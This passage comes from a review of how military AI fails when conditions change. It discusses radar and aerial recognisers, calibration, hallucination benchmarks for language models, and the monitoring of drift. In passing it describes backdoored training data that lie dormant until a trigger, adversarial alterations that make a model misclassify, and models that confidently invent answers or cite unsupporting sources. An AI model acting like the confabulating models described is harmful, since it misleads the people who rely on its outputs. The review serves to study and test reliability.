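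The review relies on public documents, so it may have missed classified programmes that have solved some of these problems. It includes no experiments and infers most of the strain it describes from what agents are like and what test methods require. It also excludes image recognisers and chatbots that keep no context between questions, so its conclusions don't automatically extend to the systems that armed forces have used longest.

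Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability, the assumption that a person can understand an agent and stop it in time. Evidence for it has to come from experiments with human operators, which the 240 practices did not cover. The assumption also depends on the results for stability, because operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance stays steady long enough to measure.

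## Laboratory evidence on changed conditions: why failures are hard to foresee

A test score depends on what the testers put into the test. Suppose a model identifies 95% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 40% in snow. On a test set that is 90% clear and 10% snow, its score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

In a theatre where 60% of the images show snow, a model that is 95% accurate on images without snow and 40% accurate on images with snow has an overall accuracy of 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 40% = 62%. This overall figure changes with the share of snow images, even when the model and its accuracy in snow stay the same.

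A force could have predicted the 62% if it had a weather forecast and the model's separate scores for each kind of weather. The total score alone would not have been enough, because a model that scored 89.5% in all weather would have the same total and would still score 89.5% in snow. Even the separate scores may allow only a rough prediction. If the test set contained 1,000 images, only 100 of them showed snow, so the 40% score for snow has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the prediction for the theatre ranges from about 56% to 68%. If the theatre also has smoke, which the test set lacked, the force has no score for smoke to include in the calculation.

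*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when snow covers the ground. In a label shift, each kind of object looks the same but becomes more or less common, as when a model is moved from a base where missile carriers are common to a city where they are rare. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. For example, an army that captures enemy tanks and uses them creates a concept shift for any model that labels tanks as friendly or hostile by their type.

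### How a model learns the wrong feature

Training starts with a network whose internal numbers, often many millions, are more or less random. The network receives a labelled image and produces a score for each possible label. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this for thousands of images, many times over. Any pattern of pixels that tends to accompany the right label helps to reduce the error, whether it lies on a vehicle or on the grass next to it. Engineers then test the network on images held back from the same collection, which have the same grass.

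A model that has to tell tanks from lorries might have two clues, the vehicle's outline and the ground beneath it. The outline gives the right answer in 90% of the training images. The ground gives it in 95%, because the people who collected the images happened to park most of the tanks on grass and most of the lorries on gravel. If the clues err independently and the two vehicles are equally common, the most accurate rule weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the outline and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the ground. The model therefore follows the ground whenever the clues disagree, and is right 95% of the time on both the training images and the held-back images. Once drivers choose where to park regardless of vehicle, the ground is right only half the time, and so is the model, although the outline alone would still be right 90% of the time. Specialists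 call a clue like the ground a shortcut.

Synthetic aperture radar uses radio echoes to make pictures of the ground, even at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the main test for recognising vehicles in these pictures has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles from the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neural networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on MSTAR images after setting the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

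This shows that the ground contains most of the information needed to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image would use it, since this network had only the ground to learn from. An experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, is better evidence on that point. They removed the ground from the images given to an already trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle instead (27%). Some of that drop may come from the removal itself, because a vehicle with no background is unlike the training images.

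### Models with equal scores that fail differently

Around 2019, researchers built benchmarks to measure how well image models work when conditions change. They started from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday things. ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, adds simulated snow, blur, pixelation and other corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs at several strengths. ObjectNet, by Barbu and colleagues, contains new photographs of familiar objects in more varied settings and positions. Both became standard examples of how far models fall short of people, who find most of these changes easy.

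The usual explanation for failures under changed conditions was a mismatch between training and use. If the training data reward the wrong clue, every model trained on them should learn that clue and fail in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argued that failures also have another cause, which is that many different models can fit the same data equally well. The data give no reason to prefer one of these models, so the training procedure picks one more or less arbitrarily. The researchers call such a procedure underspecified. To demonstrate underspecification, they trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training.

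| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

A buyer who compared these models on ordinary photographs would have found that they performed almost the same. On pixelated images, a model one standard deviation below the mean would score about 17%, and a model one standard deviation above it about 22%. The ordinary score did not help predict which model would do better, because its correlation with accuracy on each type of image corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero. The correlations between corruption types were also too weak to distinguish from zero, so a model that performs relatively well on blurred images may perform relatively badly on images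 with altered contrast.

The choice of seed mattered much less than the change in conditions, though. Pixelation lowered the average model's score by 56 points, while the seed typically changed it by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a much larger model. It did better on every corruption (scoring 55.5% with pixelation), but its results still varied more in the stress tests than on ordinary photographs. In their closest parallel to a new military sensor, ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random seed, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. A retrained model therefore needs to be retested under stress as well as on the standard test, even if its data have hardly changed.

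### Radar and aerial images under new conditions

More recent experiments use images closer to those that armed forces collect. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a radar benchmark that is much larger than MSTAR. It covers 40 civilian vehicles in five kinds of scene, which a drone recorded at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and in two radar bands. Its designers tested ten models, first on images similar to the training images and then with one condition changed at a time. Four of the ten show the range of results, as percentages of vehicles correctly identified:

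| Model | Similar conditions | New radar band | Steeper angles | New scenes | Other sides of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4 | 89.2 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0 | 88.4 | 43.1 | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| HDANet | 89.1 | 79.5 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 16.4 |
| ViT | 76.4 | 65.7 | 30.4 | 12.9 | 29.0 |

The best model's score fell by 77 points when the setting changed from open ground to city, factory and woodland, but by only 7 with a new radar band, which sounds like a drastic change. The models tested on new conditions had fewer training images, but this explains little of the difference between the two drops, since the models for the new band were trained on 27,711 images and those for the new scenes on 19,584.

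The ordinary score predicts accuracy well after some of these changes and barely at all after others. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy in similar conditions and accuracy on the new band is 0.92, so a buyer who picked the top scorer would have chosen well. For new scenes the correlation is 0.10. HDANet, fifth in the ordinary test, came first in the new scenes, and ViT, last in the ordinary test, was best at recognising vehicles from sides it had not seen. Ten models are a small sample, but a buyer would have needed to know which change was coming to know whether the ordinary score was useful.

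Shaya repeated the change of scene to find out how much of the loss came from the ground. His network scored 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones. When he trained and tested it on the vehicle alone, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so including the ground had lowered its accuracy there. But removing the ground recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points, and a network without this shortcut would still be wrong on more than two-thirds of the new images. Most of the loss must have another cause, probably the shadows and stray echoes from nearby buildings and trees, which change how the vehicle itself appears.

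A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either. It matched Shaya's main network on whole MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but beat it by 6 percentage points on images with no vehicle in them. In the new scenes, it scored only 16.8%.

Changes of angle had more regular effects. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy was 83% to 89% at the angle used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Since a radar's operators know the angle of each image, they could use these averages to decide when to call in an analyst. But individual results varied widely, from 37% to 73% at a gap of 15 degrees.

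Shaya also found that filling most of the gaps in a network's training library can make it worse at identifying the vehicles that are still incomplete, an effect few testers would have guessed. He gave the network training images of 30 vehicles at two angles and of the other ten at only one, as might happen when an intelligence service has an incomplete library of enemy equipment. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network identified the ten incomplete vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. It misidentified about nine in ten images of the incomplete vehicles as one of the other 30. Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author and most of its results come from one network, but he ran every experiment three times and the effect appeared each time.

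In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, a study funded by DARPA and the US Army, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to produce ordinary aerial images of a city. They trained six object detectors, one each for clear weather, rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, and tested them on three sets of images in which several kinds of bad weather could occur at once. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its detections that are correct). The clear-weather detector scored 0.68 in clear weather but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on the three mixed sets. On the set where it scored 0.15, it found 14% of the objects, and 16% of its detections were correct.

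Training in any one kind of bad weather helped with the mixtures, but no detector scored more than 0.32 on the worst mixture. The visible difference between training and test images did not reliably predict performance either. Ngu and colleagues measured that difference and singled out fog as especially far from the test images, yet the fog-trained detector scored 0.55 on the first mixture, close to the best score of 0.57. These detectors were trained on only 1,000 simulated images each and were mediocre to begin with, so the size of the falls is weak evidence about how a well-funded military system would perform.

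### Gradual drift and deliberate deception

Drift is harder to notice than a sudden shift because each step is small. If the share of snow in the first example rises from 10% to 60% over ten weeks, accuracy falls by 2.75 points a week. If analysts check 200 outputs a week, chance alone typically moves the weekly score by about 3 points from one week to the next, so no single week's drop stands out. Comparing each week's score with the first week's would probably reveal the fall by the third or fourth week, but only if someone makes the comparison and knows the right answers.

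The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their study for the US Air Force, also lists dirt on sensors and sensor software updates among the causes of drift. It describes detecting such shifts as a major challenge but does not measure how fast accuracy declines. Laboratory benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this, since most compare one fixed collection of images with another.

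An opponent can choose or change the conditions on purpose. An enemy who learns that a recogniser is right only 40% of the time in snow can move his vehicles when it snows, so the relevant figure is the recogniser's lowest accuracy across the conditions he can create or wait for. The National Academies list camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to attack a model without breaking into a computer. They also cite an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a model classified them as speed limit signs. If someone has tampered with the training data, a model may behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, and testers cannot try every possible trigger.

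Much of this requires skill or inside knowledge, but some may not. The radar models did worst among buildings and trees, where armies already hide vehicles from human observers.

### Language models and agents

A language model takes words as input, so the phrasing of a request is part of its operating conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

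To measure variation between identical runs, the researchers gave each agent every task five times. If p is the share of those runs that succeed, the task's consistency is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency, and an agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time and have very different consistency. If an agent always completes the same 60% of tasks, its users can learn which work to give it, which they can't do if it has a 60% chance of success on every task.

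Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words wherever the supplier allowed it. The runs still varied, probably because a busy server groups and orders its calculations differently from moment to moment, which changes the rounding. In practice, the same language model on a shared server can therefore give different outputs for the same input.

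The researchers also rewrote each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors but the same meaning, and in separate runs made a fifth of tool calls fail. Most agents recovered well from the failed tools. Their sensitivity to wording varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a great deal on the open-ended GAIA tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended request may start a different search, and that later steps build on the mistake. They did not measure this. It would fit the contrast with failed tools, because an agent gets an error message when a tool fails but not when it misreads a request.

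Small error rates compound over a long task, as they did over the 200 statements in the draft report to Congress. If one uncorrected error spoils the result, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps correctly and a 37% chance of completing 100. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, its chance over 50 steps rises to 78%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

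The paper's main finding is that reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of rapid improvement in models, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers' reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results, and deliberately leaves out how often the agent succeeds. Under the engineering definition, an agent that completes more of its tasks is more reliable at them, and by that standard the newer models have improved substantially. The consistency measure can fall as an agent gets better, as when a model that failed a task in all five attempts begins to succeed in three of five and its score drops from 1 to 0.04.

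Rabanser and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect, so two with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to users. Their reply is fair for a headquarters that will run an agent once on a real plan and cannot take the best of five attempts. However, their evidence covers only two civilian benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and a single software setup for each. Another setup might give quite different results.

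### Which failures, and how many

Calling AI unpredictable can mean that nobody can foresee which images or tasks a model will get wrong, or that nobody can foresee how often it will be wrong. The experiments support the first claim much more strongly than the second. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 models in the same way, and pairs of them gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of these disagreements were between two wrong answers, but a tester who had studied one model's mistakes would often have been wrong about another's. Similarly, a user who sees an agent complete a task once cannot count on it to do so again. Whether a model's own confidence scores can warn of its mistakes is a separate question.

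Failure rates are more consistent than individual failures. The 50 models that disagreed about half of the ObjectNet photographs had nearly the same accuracy on them, 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Shaya's three runs in new radar scenes gave an accuracy of 22.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. So the failure rate under a new condition can be quite stable, and testers can measure it if they have a representative sample of that condition. Radar models that scored above 95% on the ordinary test lost 7 points in one new condition and 77 in another, so testers could not have deduced the failure rate from the ordinary score.

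In procurement, the Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-level scale of readiness, and a prototype that works in an operational environment reaches level 7. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that a model can reach that level and still degrade unpredictably when its inputs differ from its training data. They present no experiments of their own, and the radar results support their argument only for conditions that nobody has sampled. Testers can measure the failure rate in conditions they have sampled, and Browne and Bailey themselves recommend testing across many more scenarios, including hostile ones.

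Laboratory data cannot show what mix of conditions a future war will bring, and they include few of the conditions peculiar to war. The ATRNet-STAR team recorded civilian vehicles parked a set distance apart, mostly on calm, dry nights. Ngu and colleagues used a simulated city. Rabanser and colleagues excluded hostile manipulation from their study. Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide a vehicle or mislead an agent, so the measured drops in performance could be smaller than those in war. They could also be larger, because a military developer may have far more training data than a university and can add images from a new theatre within weeks. The published benchmarks show that a change of surroundings can cut a recogniser's accuracy from 96% to 20%. How often that happens to fielded systems depends on their training data and on where commanders send them.

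## Laboratory evidence on warning signs: why failures can go unseen

Since nobody can say in advance which images or questions a model will get wrong, operators would like the model to warn them when it is likely to be wrong. Most models do attach some measure of confidence to their outputs. An image classifier's confidence in a label is that label's share of the total score of 1, which the classifier calculates from a raw score sᵢ for each label:

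confidence in label i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a classifier can label objects only as tanks, lorries or buses, and the camera picks up a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 5 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the display shows "tank, 98%". The formula that converts scores to percentages compares only those three labels, with no option for "none of these", so the 98% means only that the harvester looks much more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus.

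A machine learning model can answer "not knowing that it doesn't know", according to *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), a paper written partly for military readers. The paper gives the example of a language model that received a riddle in which the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother, and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. Both the answer and the explanation fit the usual version of the riddle, which is widespread on the web. Nothing in the form of the answer gives operators a reason to check it, but experiments would be needed to show whether they catch such errors.

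### Measuring calibration

A confidence figure is useful if it matches how often the model is right, and this match is called calibration. Of all the images that a well-calibrated classifier labels with 90% confidence, 90% have the right label. To measure calibration, testers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. The most common measure, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the expected calibration error (ECE). In practice it is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

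ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. An invented test on 1,000 images might give these results:

| Images in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 96% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.07. In the last bin, the stated confidence implies 20 errors, but there are 50. If analysts check every image in the two lower bins, which hold half the images, and make no mistakes, they will find 180 of the 230 errors. They will miss the other 50, which are in the high-confidence bin.

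*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that ECE can be substantially biased and depends on how testers choose the bins. A low ECE can also be uninformative. The model above is right on 77% of the images, so if it had stated 77% confidence for every image, its ECE would have been zero, but those confidence scores would not have helped anyone find its errors. Testers therefore also need to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Good separation and low calibration error can conflict. In *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, some rival methods predicted failures slightly better than the paper's own method but had a higher calibration error.

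### Confidence under changed conditions

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift. Recent papers still start from that result, and newer models have the same problem.

The simplest case is a label shift, because its effect can be calculated. Suppose the missile-carrier recogniser from the earlier example shows 92% for each alert, which is correct near the base, where one vehicle in ten is a carrier. If the share of carriers changes from π to π′, the odds that an alert is right change too:

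new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

The old odds are about 11 to 1. In the city, where one vehicle in a thousand is a carrier, the formula divides them by 111, which gives a probability of about 9%, but the display still shows 92%. The recogniser's overall accuracy has risen from 98.9% to 99.0%, because nearly all the vehicles are now of the kind it rarely gets wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which sets out the same correction in logarithms, describes a general pattern in which calibration degrades faster than accuracy. An engineer could correct the display with one line of code if carriers look the same in both places and somebody knows how rare they are in the city.

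When the images change, there is no such formula. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images with varying amounts of cloud. At the third level of severity, one model's ECE was 0.400, so its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 percentage points on average. The researchers tried temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides all the raw scores by a number T before converting them to confidences. With T = 2, the harvester in the first example would be "tank, 82%" instead of "tank, 98%". The researchers chose T using clear images, because those are what a user would have when setting up the system. The correction therefore did not account for cloud, and the ECE under cloud was 0.403 after it was applied.

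One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own words. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated reasoning models on maths problems in one group of languages and tested them on problems in another. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 for word probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's own method, which learns from whether a model's repeated answers agree. *CALIBER* trained models to state their confidence on maths questions, then tested them on science and general knowledge. Their calibration mostly improved there too, but the researchers called unfamiliar tasks "challenging" because of the remaining errors.

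Recalibration can work well given correct answers from the new conditions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Li and Yang showed that as few as 50 labelled examples can recover most of the lost calibration. A company sorting emails can easily collect that many, but a force that has just arrived in a new theatre may not have 50 confirmed identifications, and it will need a new set each time conditions change.

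### Detectors and ensembles

Another approach is to add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector measures how far the model's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the unfamiliar images but also raises more false alarms on familiar ones.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and analysts may well learn to ignore them. If the force moves to a theatre where 60% of images are unfamiliar, the detector flags 5,600 of the 10,000 and still misses 600 unfamiliar ones. Flagging that many images defeats the purpose of having the recogniser.

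Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably identify errors, because a model can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. Ngu and colleagues' fog-trained model, for instance, did comparatively well on images far from its training data. Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous, such as when the enemy captures a tank that still looks familiar but whose old label is now wrong.

A related method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training examples. In *Beyond Accuracy*, replacing the final stage of the satellite models with a Gaussian process roughly halved their overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. The remaining overconfidence was still large.

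In an ensemble, engineers train several models on the same data from different random starting points, average their outputs, and treat wide disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Under cloud, ensembles only partly helped the satellite models and left a large calibration error. They also need several trained classifiers instead of one. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that none of the methods it tried can really repair calibration afterwards, and that designers have to plan for changed conditions and measure calibration in them.

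### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. One way to set the confidence threshold is to run the model on questions with known answers and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate below a target α. This comes with a mathematical guarantee as long as later questions resemble the earlier ones. The version in *Pause and Reflect* (2026) abstains every time if it has fewer than 1/α − 1 questions with known answers, which is 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

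*Pause and Reflect* tested thresholds on questions that differed from those used to set them. When thresholds set on easier maths problems were applied to harder ones, two small models had error rates several times the target. A third, which was about equally accurate on both sets, stayed close to the target. Resetting the thresholds with 25 labelled questions from the harder set brought error rates back under control in every case, but the models then answered fewer questions.

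Chatbots usually have no such threshold, and users depend on the model to say that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, and gave it no search tools. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

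hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer without warning when it can't answer a question correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, yet its rate was 26%. General ability did not reliably predict which models would decline when they couldn't answer correctly.

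The best results from October 2026 are much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, gives a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, about 10%. That is a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The same calculation for Carbon gives about 59% correct and 5% wrong. An analyst who can look up missing answers elsewhere would probably prefer Carbon, although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

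A low rate on its own proves little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the benchmark's earlier version, at 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined nearly everything.

### Confabulation rates by task

A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warned that frontier models hallucinate on "roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries". The figures come from *HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who tested 13 models, none of them released after 2024. The 85% belongs to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not at the frontier even then. The 27% belongs to Llama 3.1 405B, which declined to answer more than half of the questions. Both figures are also shares of the answers that the models attempted, not of all queries. Converting four of the results to shares of all questions gives a different picture:

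| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 73.4% | 13.9% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o and the small Llama model have similar rates in the last column, but GPT-4o gave about five times as many wrong answers as the Llama model and six times as many right ones. The commentary is right that reliability varies enormously by task, but its figures are not for the models the Pentagon was buying in 2026.

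Longer answers with citations resemble staff work more closely. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and required sources for factual claims outside programming. They retrieved the cited documents and checked whether the text supported each claim. Web search made the sources much more likely to be real. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. But even with web search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. A reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper will feel reassured, but would have to read the paper to find the error.

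Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. In a separate set of short questions, models often declined to answer about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had invented, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. This is a concern for intelligence work, much of which involves real units, places and people that appear in few public documents.

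Models can still fabricate information when given source documents, though having the facts in front of them should help. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports how often models added or distorted information when working from a source text. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models large sets of documents and asked about things that did not exist in them. Fabrication mostly rose with the amount of text.

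| Task | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Cited answers without web search (*HalluHard*) | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 53.8% | GPT-5 nano, 85.1% |
| Cited answers with web search (*HalluHard*) | Claude Opus 4.5, 30.2% | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 38.2% |
| Working from a supplied text (FaithJudge) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.3% | Qwen2.5-72B, 20.7% |
| Questions about things absent from supplied documents (*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation*) | GLM-4.5 with shorter documents, 0% | Granite-4-Tiny with longer documents, 96.3% |

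These rates aren't comparable across rows, because each benchmark counts something different, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Even within one benchmark, the count can depend on style. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take both images and text, found that a longer answer with more alternatives could score worse than a shorter one with much the same factual content. Refusals and unusable answers also lower the share of outputs that contain an invention, without making the remaining outputs any better. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which studied software packages invented by models, found that models declined or returned no usable code in 1.3% to 31.5% of cases.

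Suppliers' own figures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% within hours and then restored it to 4.2%, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items. Without seeing the test questions, a military buyer can't tell whether the 4.2% rate applies to the work it wants done.

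### Waiting for the facts

If the model gives no warning, its owner can still notice a decline by comparing outputs with ground truth. Suppose a recogniser has been right 95% of the time and its accuracy falls to 90%. The owner wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of outcomes to check is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

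where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and set the 5% and the 80%. With 0.95 and 0.90, n is about 150. In 150 outcomes, the owner would expect seven or eight errors at the old accuracy and 15 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 12. A collapse to 80% would show up after only about 22 checks, while a fall from 99% to 98%, which doubles the number of errors, would take nearly 800.

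The number of decisions that pass in the meantime is much larger. If the owner learns the truth about a share f of outputs, after a delay of d days, and the system produces r outputs a day, the total is

150/f + r × d

If the system produced 200 outputs a day, and the owner checked one in 20 and got each result three weeks later, it would take 36 days to collect 150 results. About 720 of the 7,200 decisions made in that time would have been based on wrong outputs, compared with 360 at the old accuracy.

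The American campaign Operation Epic Fury involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to *War on the Rocks*. In a hypothetical case, a model supplies an identification for every strike, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 90% on the first day. Investigators can establish the facts for one strike in 50, three weeks after it happens. They would have 150 results on about the 43rd day, after the campaign had ended. By then the drop would have caused about 650 additional wrong identifications.

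The formula also assumes that the 150 outcomes are a random sample, which wartime data seldom are. Investigators are much more likely to hear about a bus that was hit than about a missile carrier that software labelled as a bus, so a force could have plenty of data on false alarms and almost none on misses. Random checks are practical when the truth is in a document. For *HalluHard*, two postgraduates took about ten hours to check some 120 claims against research papers, so 150 would take a day or two. An office can't check identifications on the ground at its own pace.

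Without ground truth, operators can monitor a model's average confidence as a substitute for measuring its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, the two are equal, so a drop in confidence reveals a drop in accuracy. But changed conditions spoil calibration, so this method is least trustworthy when accuracy is likely to have fallen. A change in average confidence is a good reason to start checking, but a steady average is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

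### Agreement among copies

An operator who doubts an answer may ask a second copy of the model. The second copy adds nothing if it has the same settings and input and runs identically, and a little if its output is partly random. If a model is wrong on 10% of images, three independent models of that quality would all be wrong on only 0.1%. But if every copy gets the same 8% of images wrong because of something learned in training, and the other errors are independent, three copies will all be wrong on about 8% of images, and so will a hundred.

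Comparing models from different training runs doesn't solve this. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image models were each right on about 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, but a typical pair gave the same answer on 49%. The two can't both have been right on more than 26%, so they agreed on the same wrong label for at least 23% of the photographs. At least 47% of their agreements were therefore wrong, so although disagreement was a useful warning in that test, agreement gave little assurance that a label was right.

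The same effect can occur within a single language model. *Pause and Reflect* uses a rule that lets a model answer a question only when enough of its repeated attempts agree. With an error target of 5%, one model abstained on every question in a set of maths problems, however many examples the researchers used to set the rule. The model had given the same wrong answer in every attempt so often that even full agreement was not reliable enough to meet the target.

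This matters for a force that gives one model to many headquarters. If three staffs ask it about the same ship and get the same false answer, a commander may mistake the answers for three independent reports. *War on the Rocks* reported that the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026, so a staff could in principle ask a different company's model. That should be better than asking a second copy of the same one, but how much better depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppliers train their models on much the same public text, so a staff would have to measure how often the models make the same errors on its own questions before treating agreement as confirmation.

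## Experiments with human operators: whether people catch the errors

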